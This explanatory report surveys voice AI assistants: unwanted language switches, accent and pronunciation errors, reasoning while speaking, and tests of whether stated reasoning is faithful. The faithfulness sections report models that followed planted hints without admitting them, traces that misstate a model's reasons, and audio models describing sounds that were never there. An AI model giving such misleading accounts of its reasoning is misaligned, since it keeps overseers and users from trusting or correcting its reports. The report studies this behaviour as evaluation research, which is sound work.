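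Unwanted switches are easier to notice, and Kim and colleagues warn that users may take text in an unexpected language as a sign that the system is biased against their accent. They measured how often a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced characters from an unexpected script when it transcribed real requests in a single language. When the model wasn't told the language, it did this in 1.0% of English requests, 1.7% of Korean ones and 2.2% of French ones. Telling it the right language reduced the rates to 0.8%, 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively. Telling it that Korean requests were in Japanese raised the Korean rate to 3.5%.

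A reply in the right language can still contain pieces of another. When Korean was the main language in *OLA*, an average of 5.4% of replies included a sentence in an unrelated language, and 2.5% had stray characters from one. Ray and colleagues' reviewers noticed English computer terms in spoken replies, including "user id" in Spanish and "toggle data" in Mandarin. The assistants had probably copied these terms from their instructions or tools.

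Google acknowledges some of these problems in its live translator. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), language detection can have difficulty with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches, and the translator may not filter out all background noise. The June version, *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, has the same warning about language detection. Neither version gives error rates, so a clinic can't tell how often to expect a problem.

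This warning is about a translator and may not apply equally to Google's conversational models. Google DeepMind's (2026) card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, published in March, lists no language limits of its own and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is an index with entries up to November 5, 2026. It includes Gemini 3.8 Audio but not Gemini 4 Live, which came out in December.

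Developers have also reported unwanted language switches. The forum post *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview, cascade failure on mobile cellular (5G↔4G handoff)* describes an assistant for diagnosing boat engines that changed from English to Portuguese about 10 to 15 minutes into a session, although the user had not spoken any Portuguese. The phone had been moving between 4G and 5G offshore, and the developer suspected that damaged audio had made the model misidentify the language. The cause is unconfirmed, and one session doesn't show how common the problem is.

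The developer proposed instructing the model to use English. That may suit a boat owner who speaks only English, but it would create the opposite error for the clinic's bilingual caller. The clinic could instead allow English and Spanish and tell the assistant not to switch its reply language over a single word, a name or an unclear sound. The assistant would still switch for a caller who asked for the other language or spoke a whole turn in it.

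### Accent and pronunciation

A correct answer in the right language can still be hard to understand. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, it warned of accents and gaps in fluency. It said it had optimised the model for some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT, but did not name them. According to tportal's *Bez umjetnih stanki*, the assistant had a strong American accent and sounded unnatural in a demonstration of live translation into Hindi. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a language's popularity may be a poor guide to how well the model speaks it.

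Mixed-language replies are harder still. Liu and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe the models' replies to CS3-Bench's open requests. It recognised between 51% of the English words for VocalNet-ML and 87% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Whisper may have missed some words that were spoken clearly, but the models differed widely under the same test. Qwen3-Omni answered by far the most knowledge questions correctly, but in *VocalBench-zh* Whisper recognised only 72% of the English words in its open replies.

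Ray and colleagues checked commercial assistants' speech by having a Gemini model compare the audio with the text it was supposed to match. About 20% of Grok's replies had a noticeable error, compared with 6–9% for the GPT and Gemini systems. Across 72,164 replies, the most common faults were:

- 3,467 in which the assistant read out punctuation or formatting
- 1,389 with mispronounced words
- 1,094 with errors in numbers, dates or amounts of money

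The last group is the smallest but could do the most harm. If the clinic's assistant books Tuesday the 13th but says "the 30th", the calendar will be right but the patient will come on the wrong day. The study could not detect this harm because its simulated callers read the assistant's words as text instead of listening to them.

Fluency problems were much more common than mispronunciations. Depending on the system, 30–43% of replies contained unnatural phrasing. For example, one assistant said in Portuguese *nenhum voo ainda foi voado*, literally "no flight has yet been flown". In Hindi, where verbs can show the speaker's gender, the assistants referred to themselves as male in about half of the calls despite having female voices. The researchers had forgotten to tell the assistants which gender to use. When they did so in a small follow-up test, gender agreement errors fell in Portuguese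 but rose in Hindi.

OpenAI made an updated voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, the default for ChatGPT Plus and higher plans on October 15, 2026, and gave developers access in November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). OpenAI says the update improved multilingual speech and voice fidelity, and made the model more reliable with letters and numbers. That reliability would be especially useful to the clinic, which has to get dates and appointment codes right. But without published test results for accents or mixed speech, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem OpenAI acknowledged in July remains.

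## Why is it harder to reason while talking?

A language model reasons by writing text one token at a time, which takes time. Suppose the clinic's caller wants the earliest blood test that falls outside her working hours and lets her fast overnight, and the model needs 300 tokens to work this out. At 40 tokens a second, the speed used for the main results in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026), she would hear nothing for 7.5 seconds. In the 230 milliseconds that people usually leave between turns, the model could write only nine tokens.

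A text chatbot has the same delay, but its user can look away or skim the reasoning. A caller hears silence and may think the line has dropped. A voice assistant also can't take back what it has said, so it has to build on it. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares speech to a live performance and text to drafting, where a model can try one approach, find a mistake and start again before it shows an answer.

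### How large was the gap in 2025?

Lin and colleagues built a test called VERA from five existing written tests, which cover competition mathematics, web research, graduate-level science, long documents and short factual questions. Language models rewrote the questions so that people could follow them by ear, and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. The researchers asked 12 voice systems the 2,931 spoken questions and compared the answers with those of text models.

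| | Mathematics | Average of the five subjects | Time to first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 6.1% | 11.3% | 2.7 s |
| LiveAnswer (GPT-5 with a separate narrator) | 59.1% | 27.0% | 10.5 s |
| GPT-4o (text) | 10.4% | 16.5% | 1.0 s |
| GPT-5 (text, low reasoning effort) | 74.8% | 51.7% | 4.5 s |
| GPT-5 (text, high reasoning effort) | 63.5% | 54.0% | 35.9 s |

In the paper's main comparisons, the voice scores were 6.1% in mathematics and 11.3% on average, compared with 74.8% and 54.0% for text. The two text scores come from different settings of GPT-5, because more reasoning raised its average but lowered its mathematics score.

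These comparisons probably overstate the effect of voice. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, but GPT-4o, an older text model that doesn't, scored only about four points higher than GPT-realtime in mathematics and five points higher on average. Most of the gap is therefore between models that reason first and models that don't. The text models could also search the web, while GPT-realtime could not. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of speech.

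They also examined two possible remedies, one of which was more time to think. The thinking mode of Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but average accuracy fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. This is weak evidence against thinking time in general, since the model got every mathematics question wrong in both modes.

The other remedy was LiveAnswer, a cascaded system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model turned it into speech. It scored more than twice as high as GPT-realtime but about half as high as GPT-5 did in text. Much of the loss came from the long documents, where LiveAnswer got 0.2% and GPT-5 at low effort got 80.8%. Those questions require exact wording, which the faster model changed. Without them, the averages would be about 34% for LiveAnswer and 44% for GPT-5. Part of the 10.5-second delay is also fixable, because speech recognition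 took 9.7 seconds. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* concludes in its 2026 conference abstract that "every reasonable mitigation fails", which is too strong given that LiveAnswer more than doubled GPT-realtime's score.

GPT-realtime and similar models tended to give fluent, complete answers that were wrong, while LiveAnswer more often contradicted itself or added unsupported facts.

### How far have newer systems closed the gap?

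OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026 and described it as its first voice model with GPT-5-level reasoning. Developers can set its reasoning effort to minimal, low, medium, high or xhigh. OpenAI made "low" the default to keep delays short.

The effort setting makes a large difference to scores on Big Bench Audio, a test of spoken logic questions. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists scores for GPT-Realtime-2 of 71.8% at minimal effort, 93.3% at medium and 96.6% at high. At minimal effort, it did worse than the previous model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, which scored 81.4% according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations*. The leaderboard has no score for the default setting.

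More reasoning also used to delay the first sound. In May, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported a delay of 1.12 seconds at minimal effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort. By late November, the leaderboard listed these delays as 1.12 and 1.14 seconds. As with Gemini 4 Live, though, the first sound may not be part of the answer.

The 96.6% on Big Bench Audio is not comparable with the 11.3% on VERA. The August 2025 version of GPT-realtime, apparently the one that averaged 11.3% on VERA, scores 83.3% on Big Bench Audio. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes Big Bench Audio as 1,000 questions of four kinds, which ask whether an argument is valid, whether a set of directions leads back to the start, how many objects are in a list, or whether someone is telling the truth. One of the directions questions reads: "Take 10 steps. Turn around. Take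 4 steps. Take 6 steps. Turn around." (The answer is yes.) Three of the four kinds have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong would score about 38%.

Voice models can now be both fast and accurate on questions at this easier level. Ten systems on the November leaderboard scored above 97%. One of them, Eleven Realtime v1 Max, scored 98.8% and made its first sound after 0.57 seconds. Scores are now so high that the test can't distinguish between the best systems.

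GPT-Realtime-2 appears to have no published VERA score, so evidence on harder questions is indirect. GPT-realtime got 0.8% of VERA's web questions right, which were taken from BrowseComp, while OpenAI reports 75.2% for GPT-Live-1 with delegation. The two tests didn't use exactly the same questions or search tools, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

Long conversations remain difficult. On Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model retains instructions, stays consistent and handles spoken corrections, GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48.5% of conversations at its highest effort setting, compared with 34.7% for GPT-Realtime-1.5.

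### Think first, then speak

The simplest method is to finish reasoning before speaking. It is usually the most accurate because the model can correct its mistakes before the user hears them. *VoxMind* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that uses tools, treats the delay as necessary for correct answers.

Reasoning before speaking can cause a long delay. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave grade-school mathematics problems to a text model with 7 billion parameters. The model typically took 8.1 seconds to finish reasoning, and a second model then needed 0.4 seconds to write the first words to speak. The system answered 93.2% of the problems correctly. An assistant can fill the wait with filler phrases, but the answer still typically takes at least 8.5 seconds to begin.

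### Rewrite the reasoning as speech

Reading the reasoning aloud would avoid the silence, but written reasoning is long and full of formulas. A developer can tell the model to reason in short, speakable sentences instead, or train it to do so. Woo and colleagues found that both approaches made the model less accurate, so they left its reasoning alone and added a smaller model to rewrite it:

1. The reasoning model works through the problem in text, line by line.
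2. After each line, the smaller model either waits for more or writes a short spoken summary of the reasoning since its last one.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the summary aloud while the reasoning continues.

To train the smaller model, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini solve problems, summarise its solutions for a listener and place each part of the summary after the step it described.

All the methods in the table use the same reasoning model. GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems, and SciBench contains university-level science problems. The delays exclude speech synthesis.

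| | GSM8K | SciBench | Words per GSM8K answer | Delay before the first words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning aloud | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 | 0.6 s |
| Tell the model to be speakable | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 | 0.5 s |
| Train the model to be speakable | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 | 0.5 s |
| Reason fully, then rewrite | 93.2% | 47.4% | 42 | 8.5 s |
| Rewrite while reasoning | 92.7% | 47.3% | 44 | 3.2 s |

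Rewriting during the reasoning cut the delay by more than half with almost no loss on the easier problems, but it requires running a second model alongside the first. Three seconds is still a long silence on the phone, and the first words describe an early step, not the answer.

Woo and colleagues argue that the rewriting model adds no new risk because it only rephrases the reasoning. But on SciBench, accuracy fell by more than three points between the reasoning and the speech, which casts some doubt on this. They suggest that the problems were too hard or too unlike the training data. When the assistant speaks early, the caller may also hear a mistake before the reasoning model finds it, a risk their tests didn't isolate.

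### Think between the words

A model can usually generate tokens faster than it needs them for speech. The surplus is available for reasoning:

reasoning tokens per second = tokens generated per second − tokens per second needed for speech

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which generates about 100 tokens a second on a standard graphics processor. It reserves 20 tokens each second for the spoken reply and 80 for silent reasoning, so the model writes two tokens of the reply, then eight of reasoning, and repeats. Only the reply tokens go to the network that produces speech.

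With this fixed pattern, the amount of reasoning depends on the length of the reply. A 60-token reply comes with 240 tokens of reasoning, but a one-word reply comes with hardly any, however hard the question is.

The model can also say things it hasn't worked out yet, especially at the start, when it has to speak before it has done any reasoning. Xie and colleagues tried to prevent this through the training data. They used 3 million mathematics problems whose spoken answers began with introductory phrases, and had a GPT model reject examples that stated a result too early.

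On Spoken-MQA, a test of spoken arithmetic and word problems, Mini-Omni-Reasoner scored 68.6%, compared with 63.7% for the model it was built from. It gained 12.4 percentage points in arithmetic and 4.1 in word problems, which the abstract reports as relative gains of 19.1% and 6.4%. Some of the improvement may come from training on 3 million mathematics problems rather than from the interleaving. The larger Qwen2.5-Omni model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.8% but used 116 words per answer, compared with 43 for Mini-Omni-Reasoner.

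The model starts speaking immediately, so Xie and colleagues describe the method as having no delay. But the caller still waits for the substance of the answer, because they trained the model to put it off. The model also generates about twice as many tokens in total as the model it was built from, though the caller hears only a quarter of them.

Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-while-speaking*, alternate between longer stretches of reasoning and speech. Their model speaks a short sentence and works out the next step while the sentence plays. They aim for four parts reasoning to one part speech, which only works if the computer is fast enough. Take a sentence that lasts four seconds and contains 14 text tokens. The next stretch of reasoning would then have 56 tokens:

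- At 100 tokens a second, it takes 0.56 seconds and finishes long before the sentence does.
- At 12.5 tokens a second, it takes about 4.5 seconds, so the caller hears a half-second gap.

This calculation leaves out the work of producing the sound, so a real system needs some margin.

Du and colleagues used trial-and-error training to keep the reasoning from overrunning. The model earned a higher score for correct answers, for fluent speech and for stretches of reasoning close to a target length:

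length score = 1 − ((actual length − target length) / (half the target length))²

Scores below zero count as zero. If the target were 40 words, a stretch of 40 words would score 1, one of 50 would score 0.75, and one of 60 would score 0.

Training rewarded fluency separately because the model's reasoning could end up in its speech. An earlier version, for example, told the listener that two people's combined age was "12 + x" without explaining what *x* was. Better training data and the fluency reward raised the average fluency score from 1.65 to 1.83 out of 2.

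All the methods in the next table start from the same 3-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues used, so this comparison is fairer than theirs.

| | Average of four logic and mathematics tests | Spoken-MQA |
|---|---|---|
| Think first (trained) | 51.1% | 76.7% |
| Alternate thinking and speaking (trained) | 49.3% | 74.4% |
| Give a quick explanation (trained) | 36.9% | 53.2% |
| Give a quick explanation (untrained) | 23.9% | 69.4% |

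Alternating kept almost all the accuracy of thinking first. It beat quick explanations by 12 points on average, but part of that lead arose because training made the quick explanations much worse on Spoken-MQA. On that test, alternating beat the untrained version by only five points.

Du and colleagues recorded whether each method could respond instantly, but not how many seconds the caller waited for the first words or the answer. They tested the model only in simple turn-taking, and say that handling interruptions during reasoning will require further work.

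### Start before the caller has finished

A model can also reason while the caller is speaking. Shih, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Speech LLMs Think While Listening?* that this avoids two weaknesses of reasoning between the words of its reply: the best length for each stretch of reasoning depends on the hardware, and the model may say so much of its reasoning aloud that it delays the final answer.

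They first taught Moshi to write a reasoning trace in its text stream after the question ended. This raised its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 30.2% to 77.7%. On GSM8K, the score rose from 8.7% to only 16.1%. Part of the improvement came from also teaching Moshi to transcribe the user's speech, with a delay of about half a second. Without the transcript, the ARC-Easy score was 55.8%.

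The harder problem was deciding when to start. Starting a fixed number of words before the end doesn't work well, because the last word may be the one that matters. In "What is the capital of France?", a model can do little until it hears "France". The researchers therefore measured how complete a question is after each word:

completeness after *p* words = 1 − D(full question, first *p* words) / D(full question, no words)

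D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions is from another. A separate language model predicts the reasoning and answer from the part of the question it has seen. Completeness is 0 before the first word and 1 at the end of the question. In the training examples, the reasoning started as soon as completeness passed a threshold, such as 0.95 or 0.75. Moshi learns from these examples when to begin reasoning, so it doesn't calculate completeness during a conversation.

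Lower thresholds shortened the delay but reduced accuracy. The researchers then had the model answer the same questions several times and trained it to prefer correct answers with shorter reasoning. The delays below are measured from the end of the question to the start of the reply and are converted from the paper's count of 80-millisecond steps.

| Threshold of 0.75 | ARC-Easy | Delay | GSM8K | Delay |
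|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on shorter reasoning | 62.8% | 3.9 s | 13.8% | 6.1 s |
| After training on shorter reasoning | 65.4% | 1.0 s | 14.7% | 3.9 s |

Shih and colleagues report a 70% cut in delay with no loss of accuracy, compared with a model that already started before hearing the whole question and was less accurate as a result. On ARC-Easy, the version that waited for the whole question scored 77.7%, 12 points higher than the fast version. On GSM8K, the delay fell by only 36%.

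When the clinic caller says *Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment*, her request sounds complete, and a model could reasonably start working out how to cancel that appointment. If she then says *no, la del jueves* ("no, Thursday's"), that reasoning is wrong and the model has to start again. Shih and colleagues found that their model often failed to update its reasoning when new information arrived, which is one reason they added the second round of training.

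A voice model can reason while the caller is speaking without writing its reasoning as text. *The Silent Thought* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that does this using its internal numbers, which improved its results on nearly all tasks. This saves the model the work of writing out its reasoning, but it also means developers can't read it.

### When the computer speeds up or slows down

The number of tokens a model can use for reasoning changes from moment to moment, because a busy server generates fewer tokens a second for each caller. On an A100 graphics processor, one step of Moshi's main network takes about 26 milliseconds, so three steps would fit into each 80-millisecond frame. That would allow up to 37 text tokens a second instead of 12.5. But a model trained at one speed may fail at another.

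The failure comes from how these models track time. They number their tokens in order and use the numbers to measure how far apart things are. Two frames of audio therefore seem further apart when the model writes eight reasoning tokens between them than when it writes one, although the gap is 80 milliseconds in both cases.

In *RUBATO*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) fixed this by numbering the audio and the reasoning separately. They trained their model at only two speeds. At the slower one, it wrote one reasoning token per frame and covered the wait with spoken filler. At the faster one, it finished all its reasoning within a single frame and answered immediately. They then tested it at speeds in between.

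On spoken GSM8K problems, the best version of the model got 48.7–51.1% right across all speeds. With ordinary numbering, accuracy fell as low as 1.7%. When a second question interrupted the new model's answer to the first, it got 40.0–45.1% of the second questions right at speeds it hadn't trained on.

In tests, the first response came equally soon at every hardware speed, but the answer came up to 6.5 times sooner on faster hardware. On a slow or overloaded server, a caller would hear the assistant start talking just as soon, but then listen to filler for several times as long before the answer.

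## How do researchers test whether stated reasoning is faithful?

Researchers can test whether stated reasoning is faithful by planting a misleading hint in the question, editing the reasoning trace, or altering the evidence the trace cites. Most of these tests use text models. In the main study of audio models, the answers usually followed the written reasoning, but the reasoning sometimes described sounds that were no longer in the recording.

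### Faithful, correct and plausible

An explanation can be plausible (convincing to the reader) without being faithful, even when the answer is correct. For example, the clinic assistant picks the first day it hears but writes in its trace that the caller ruled out Thursday. A faithful trace would read "Tuesday came first, so cancel Tuesday", which would at least alert the developer to the problem.

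Correct answers often come with unfaithful explanations. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label traces from four language models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and general facts:

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The trace was unfaithful for 23% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones. A more accurate model can still be less faithful. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 75.3%, but 26% of Qwen's traces were unfaithful, compared with 22% of Llama's.

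These labels are less certain than they look because nobody can observe a model's actual reasons. The experts looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning in the text, most often a skipped step. But a model may carry out a step without writing it down, and a trace with no gaps may still misstate the model's reasons. The experts agreed closely after discussing their differences and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. Their agreement shows that they applied the same rules, but those rules could be wrong.

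### Planting a hint

The best-known test dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. Researchers now usually run the test in four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
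2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the trace gives the hint as a reason.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace admits the hint / all influenced answers

Suppose researchers ask 200 questions, the hint changes 60 answers, and the model acknowledges this in 18 of those 60 reasoning traces. The faithfulness rate is 18/60, or 30%. The other 140 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on their answers, so there was nothing to acknowledge. Dividing by all 200 would give 9%, which mixes how often the hint changes the model's answers with how often the model acknowledges it.

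Because researchers plant a hint in this test, they know one thing that influenced the answer, which they wouldn't know in an ordinary conversation. But the test can't detect influences that nobody planted, or a hint that only made the model more certain of an answer it would have given anyway. Some answers also change by chance from one run to the next, and when that happens, a reasoning trace that leaves out the hint is accurate.

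The result may also depend on whether the hint is harmful. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only harmful hints could therefore overstate how often a model acknowledges what influenced its answers.

### Twelve open models

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He asked each model 498 academic questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. The five kinds of text hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 runs, or about a third.

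Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces relied on the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo 3.1, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young's conclusion that a model's family and training method predict faithfulness better than its size is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways for the study to isolate the effect of training.

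The sixth hint had no text and simply moved the target answer to the top of the list. Only 186 answers, or 3%, changed to match, which gives a rough idea of how often answers change to the target without any persuasion. The weakest text hint, which told the model it had chosen the target answer before, changed 11% of answers. More than a quarter of those changes could therefore have been chance, which may be one reason this hint had the lowest faithfulness rate of the five text hints, at 35.5%.

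For voice assistants, the most relevant result is the difference between the trace and the final answer. Using a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a caller who heard only the final answer would have had no sign of the hint.

Young suggests that the models suppress this information in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a single choice, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it is embarrassing. The keyword search also counted any mention of a word such as "professor", even if the trace only restated the question. To test for suppression, researchers could ask each model directly what influenced its answer.

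### The score depends on the judge

Someone or something has to decide whether a trace admits the hint, and changing the judge can move a model's score by as much as 30.6 percentage points. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces:

- A search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", classed 74.4% of the traces as faithful.
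- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on any trace without a match, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, judging every trace, gave 69.7%.

The last two disagreed most about hints that apply social pressure:

| What the hint claims | Word search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
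| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For example, a trace might contain the professor's suggestion of B, followed by an analysis of the chemistry and the conclusion "I also arrive at B". The word search counts this trace as faithful because the professor is mentioned, while Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the analysis is presented as the real reason. Among the traces with a professor hint, 883 passed the search and vote but failed with Claude Sonnet 4, and only two did the reverse.

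Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to what faithfulness means in this test. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. But Claude Sonnet 4 can also be too lenient. It accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an admission that the model had used the answer tag. Young had no human labels to check any of the classifiers against.

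The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the search and vote, at 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo 3.1 rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. The model may have changed since then, but Young's hints were also more explicit than theirs, so the higher scores don't show that it improved. Faithfulness rates are comparable only when the hints and the classifier are the same.

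### Editing the trace

Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested Claude models by changing the trace instead of the question. The model writes its reasoning, the researchers edit it, and the model then answers from the edited version. They found that the influence of the trace on the answer varied greatly from task to task. The four usual edits test different possibilities:

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
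|---|---|---|
| Cut off the last steps | The model had probably settled on the answer already | The missing steps mattered |
| Insert a mistake | The model probably didn't rely on that step | The model followed the mistake |
| Replace words with filler | The extra computing time may have been enough | The content of the words mattered |
| Paraphrase the text | The meaning mattered, not the exact words | The wording may have carried hidden information |

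If a model's answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake into its reasoning, that doesn't always mean the reasoning was unfaithful. The model may detect the mistake and correct it. If the question is easy, the model may reach the same answer from almost any reasoning trace. If the answer does change, the model may be reacting to strange text that it would never have written.

A trace can also pass all these tests and still leave out the real reason for an answer. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a false proof that the answer is B, and the model then bases its answer on that proof. If researchers corrupt the proof, the answer changes, so the trace does affect the answer. But the trace doesn't reveal that the hint led the model to argue for B, which only a hint test would detect.

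### Changing the reason the trace gives

In a counterfactual test, as the term is used here, researchers assume the explanation is accurate and change the part of the input that it identifies as decisive. Researchers sometimes use the same term for edits to the trace, as Shen and colleagues do.

In the clinic example, the reason given in the trace for cancelling Tuesday's appointment is that the caller ruled out Thursday. A tester could keep the days in the same order but reverse which one the caller rules out: *No quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, sino la del jueves* ("I don't want to cancel the Tuesday appointment, but Thursday's"). If the explanation was faithful, the assistant should now cancel Thursday's appointment. If it still cancels Tuesday's, it may have been choosing the first day it heard.

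Changing one factor to see whether the answer changes is the most direct test of an explanation, but it is hard to do well. Changing one factor often changes others, and in speech a new word also changes the rhythm of the sentence. The tester should therefore also make some irrelevant changes, such as a different greeting, to see how often the answer changes anyway. An answer can also stay the same because either of two factors was enough to produce it and the tester removed only one.

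Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervened inside text models instead. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that roughly correspond to concepts. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured the effect on the direct answer:

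causal effect = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing random ones. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of this effect, and some of the concepts that mattered did not appear in the written reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore omit an important concept even when the model represents the same concepts in both cases.

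The researchers used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, so the results may not apply to problems that a model can solve only by reasoning. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders couldn't use it on GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live.

### When the evidence is a sound

With audio, stated reasoning can also go wrong by describing something the model never detected in the recording. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and the reasoning version of Audio Flamingo 3. Both can write out their reasoning before they answer a question about a recording.

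They used three sets of multiple-choice questions. SAKURA has 500 questions on each of four topics: animal sounds, emotion, the speaker's gender and the language spoken. MMAR and MMAU each have 1,000 questions on mixtures of speech, music and other sounds. The researchers changed the recordings in three ways:

- **Noise:** They added hiss at five levels. At the lowest level, the original sound had 100 times the power of the hiss, and at the highest level the hiss had 100 times the power of the sound.
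- **Silence:** They silenced between 20% and 100% of the recording, in pieces spread across its length.
- **A misleading voice:** They added a synthetic voice that repeated either the right answer or a wrong one.

A language model then compared the new trace with the original and rated their similarity from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). The table shows the lowest and highest average ratings across the question sets. The researchers used the added voice only with SAKURA.

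| Change to the recording | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 3.76–4.44 | 3.93–4.67 |
| 20% silence | 3.97–4.60 | 3.45–4.68 |
| Overwhelming noise | 2.54–3.57 | 2.27–3.22 |
| Complete silence | 2.63–3.65 | 2.35–3.39 |
| Voice repeating the right answer | 3.55–4.26 | 2.88–4.59 |
| Voice repeating a wrong answer | 2.99–3.43 | 2.49–3.86 |

Both models' answers and reasoning traces stayed fairly stable until the added noise was as strong as the original sound or more than 60% of the recording was silent.

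When the audio is replaced with complete silence, a trace that still resembles the original is a bad sign, because there is nothing to describe. Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds anyway, and its traces on MMAU kept a similarity of 3.65. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it couldn't hear anything. The difference between the models was clear for animal sounds (3.01 against 2.35) but small on MMAU. Audio Flamingo 3 did slightly better on questions about gender.

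Similarity between reasoning traces is a rough way to detect invented sounds, because two traces that discuss the same four answer choices will have a lot in common even if one correctly reports silence. Counting the traces that described an absent sound would have been clearer.

Tests with noise are harder to interpret than tests with silence. In slides from the talk *Faithful and Grounded Audio Language Models*, Subakan (2026), one of the study's four researchers, gives an example of a rooster under overwhelming noise. The trace still describes a "high-pitched, repetitive sound" typical of crowing, which the slides present as a hallucination. But the model still correctly answers that the sound is a rooster, so it may have detected the crowing through the noise.

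When the misleading voice repeated a wrong answer, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly less affected. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that people use near a television or other people. The model's stated reasoning could still be faithful, though. If the trace read "A voice says this is a dog", it would accurately show why the model answered wrongly.

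Mousavi and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a counterfactual test, using recordings that combine speech with background sounds. In one, seagulls call and water laps against a boat while someone says "Yeah! This one is much bigger!" The models are asked what the people are doing, and the answer, fishing on a boat, requires both kinds of evidence. When the researchers silenced either the speech or the background, the models' reasoning drew more on what remained, so it partly followed the evidence. But the models relied mainly on speech, and their answers were worst when they had only speech. The researchers suspect that spoken words make it easier for a model to invent the rest of the scene.

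Mousavi and colleagues also applied all four edits to the written traces. Paraphrasing almost never changed the answers. Cutting the trace short, inserting mistakes and substituting filler changed more answers the more heavily the researchers applied them. The paper concludes that the reasoning is generally faithful to the final answer. Subakan's slides are more cautious, noting that the result depends on the edit and, for filler, also on the question set.

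If the trace includes an imagined sound and the answer depends on the trace, the mistake carries through to the answer. This may help explain why reasoning used to make audio models worse. According to the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), existing audio models did better with little or no written reasoning, and longer reasoning lowered their scores further.

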